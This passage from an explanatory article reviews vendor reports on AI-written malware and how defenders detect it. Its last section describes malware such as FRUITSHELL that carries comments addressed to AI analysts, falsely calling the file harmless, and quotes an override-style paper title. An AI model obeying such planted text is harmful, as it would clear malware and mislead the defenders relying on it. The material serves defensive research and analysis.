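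These results are much weaker evidence about malware that AI rewrites. The team identified each sample by its SHA-256 hash, so it counted only exact copies of the 405 files and would have missed rewritten versions. If agents had rebuilt one of these programs a hundred times and sent each version to a different customer, the count would have stayed the same.

The low count also comes from old data. The report came out in August 2026, but the records from customers' computers cover December 2024 to June 2025. They end before Google published its account of PROMPTFLUX and about six months before the earliest activity in Anthropic's report. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the count can't be compared directly with GTG-20006.

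The 12 samples also had little to do with rewriting. According to the list of hashes, eight are builds of FunkSec, a ransomware program that its developer probably wrote with some help from a language model. (The figure in the report's text is seven, but the samples add up to 12 only if there are eight.) Unit 42 dates these builds to the first six days of January 2025 and takes the pace as a sign of AI assistance.

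The most widespread of the 12 was a fake recipe app found in more than 50 organisations. It carried a digital signature from a registered company, so a static check at first classified it as legitimate. The products then flagged it as suspicious because the customers' computers had hardly any other software from that signer and because the file's contents looked almost random, as an encrypted program's do. Running it in a sandbox confirmed that it was malicious. Unit 42 concludes from such cases that AI changes how people write malware but not how it behaves, and that existing behavioural detection is enough.

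A perfect score on 12 samples doesn't prove this. If the products caught only 78% of such malware, they would still catch 12 out of 12 about one time in 20. Even that calculation assumes the samples were independent, although most of them were builds of one program. The team also started from files already identified by somebody, so unrecognised malware could not count as a miss.

Arctic Wolf, another security company, collected 22,331 files with traces of AI use between February 2025 and February 2026, and reports that signature-based antivirus programs had missed 39% of them at the time of collection. This is compatible with Unit 42's result, because Unit 42 counted any kind of alert on a customer's computer, while Arctic Wolf looked only at signatures. Antivirus companies may also have added signatures for many of the missed files within days.

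The 39% isn't a reliable false negative rate either. Some of the files could not run, for example because the model had written code that loads a nonexistent software library, and an antivirus program that ignores a broken file hasn't missed a working threat. Arctic Wolf also selected the files with its own pattern rules, which matched habits of language models such as numbered steps, tutorial-style comments and emoji. Fixed patterns therefore found thousands of files that signatures for known malware had missed. These patterns would presumably also match a lot of harmless AI-written code, since they describe a writing style rather than harmful behavior.

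Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviews 86 customer cases from July 2025 to June 2026 that Sophos staff had tagged as involving AI. Sophos confirmed 34 as real attacks with an AI element and added four from other investigations. In 35 of these 38 cases, the attackers had abused AI products or their names, mostly with fake installers for tools such as Claude. In the other three, attackers used AI as a tool. Sophos had not confirmed any malware in its own telemetry that contacts a model while it runs.

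All these companies sell detection, so some of their claims are more believable than others. Unit 42 and Sophos found that AI malware is rare, which is fairly believable because a security company gains little from telling customers so. Claims that a company's own products caught everything are less believable because they help sell those products. Arctic Wolf likewise benefits from reporting a high failure rate for signatures, since it sells detection based on machine learning. Neither Unit 42 nor Sophos gives a false positive rate for its behavioural detectors, so nobody can judge how good they are.

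### New code in a familiar attack

The case for detecting behaviour is easier to see in a single intrusion. Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, published in July 2026, reconstructs an attack from June 3. The attacker logged in to a company's server with stolen credentials and within minutes ran a script that listed the users, computers and groups on the network. About half an hour later, the attacker brought in a legitimate program for moving large amounts of data, which criminals often use to steal files, and then ran a well-known tool that searches for shared folders.

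A language model almost certainly wrote the script. Its title included the phrases "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", which suggests the attacker may have repeatedly pasted error messages back into a chat. The script tried five ways to find the network's main server, one of which still contained an example name. It also created a neatly formatted web page about the data it had collected, which Huntress suspects the model added without being asked.

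No hash or signature existed for this script because it was written for this attack, not adapted from a listed program. The attacker will probably never use exactly the same script again. But the attack as a whole followed a pattern that Huntress has seen for years. Any script that lists the network's users has to query its directory, and the computers involved can record those queries. Huntress therefore advises defenders to look for the steps of an attack instead of particular files.

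Huntress's advice is sensible, but its case is too one-sided. The folder search tool was a known program, so exact matching could have caught that part of the attack. Administrators also list users and move large amounts of data, so a detector that raises an alarm at either step will often be wrong. Huntress, which sells this kind of monitoring, gives no false alarm rate. The attack was also quick, so a detector that needs to see two or three steps before raising an alarm may do so after the data has already gone.

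In one case in the Sophos review, investigators found the source code of a remote-control program and a record of changes showing that the attacker had built it over several days with Claude as a coding agent. Behavioural detection flagged the program as soon as it reached computers that Sophos monitored. It could not catch the initial break-in, which was through a device that nobody was monitoring.

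The same review also provides rare evidence about false positives. In 25 of the 86 cases that Sophos staff had tagged, harmless AI coding tools had set off behavioural detectors. Coding agents run commands, download software and change files in quick succession, much as an intruder does. These false alarms are likely to become more common as more people use these agents.

### Text that misleads AI analysts

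Attackers can try to influence detectors that interpret code by writing messages to them, a weakness that hash matching doesn't share. Many companies now extract the text from a suspicious file and ask a language model what the file does. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes malware written with such analysis in mind. Fetterman's team at Cisco Talos, the research arm of a company that also sells security products, found 84 samples in four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026, that contain sentences addressed to an AI analyst.

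The earliest is FRUITSHELL, a short script that gives an attacker control of a computer, and one of the three families that Google had seen in real operations. It begins with a comment, addressed to any AI reader, that falsely describes the script as harmless and only generating prime numbers. The comment has no effect when the script runs, so a sandbox would record the same behaviour with or without it. A signature for the rest of the script would also still match. The trick works only on a model that mistakes a sentence in the file for an instruction from its user. Contestants exploited the same confusion in the email contest.

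The attack doesn't work reliably: in the team's tests, the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. That is still a high rate for an attack that takes only one line of text. It would be a serious problem for a company that let a single model decide whether a file is safe, but less so where the model's verdict is one of several checks.

Fetterman argues that such text is always detectable because it has to be in plain language for the model to read it. Over 15 months, the team found the FRUITSHELL comment word for word in nine other scripts by at least four people. An exact-match signature for that comment would have caught them all, but it would miss a reworded version. Fetterman recommends keeping AI in the analysis but building the system to treat text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction.
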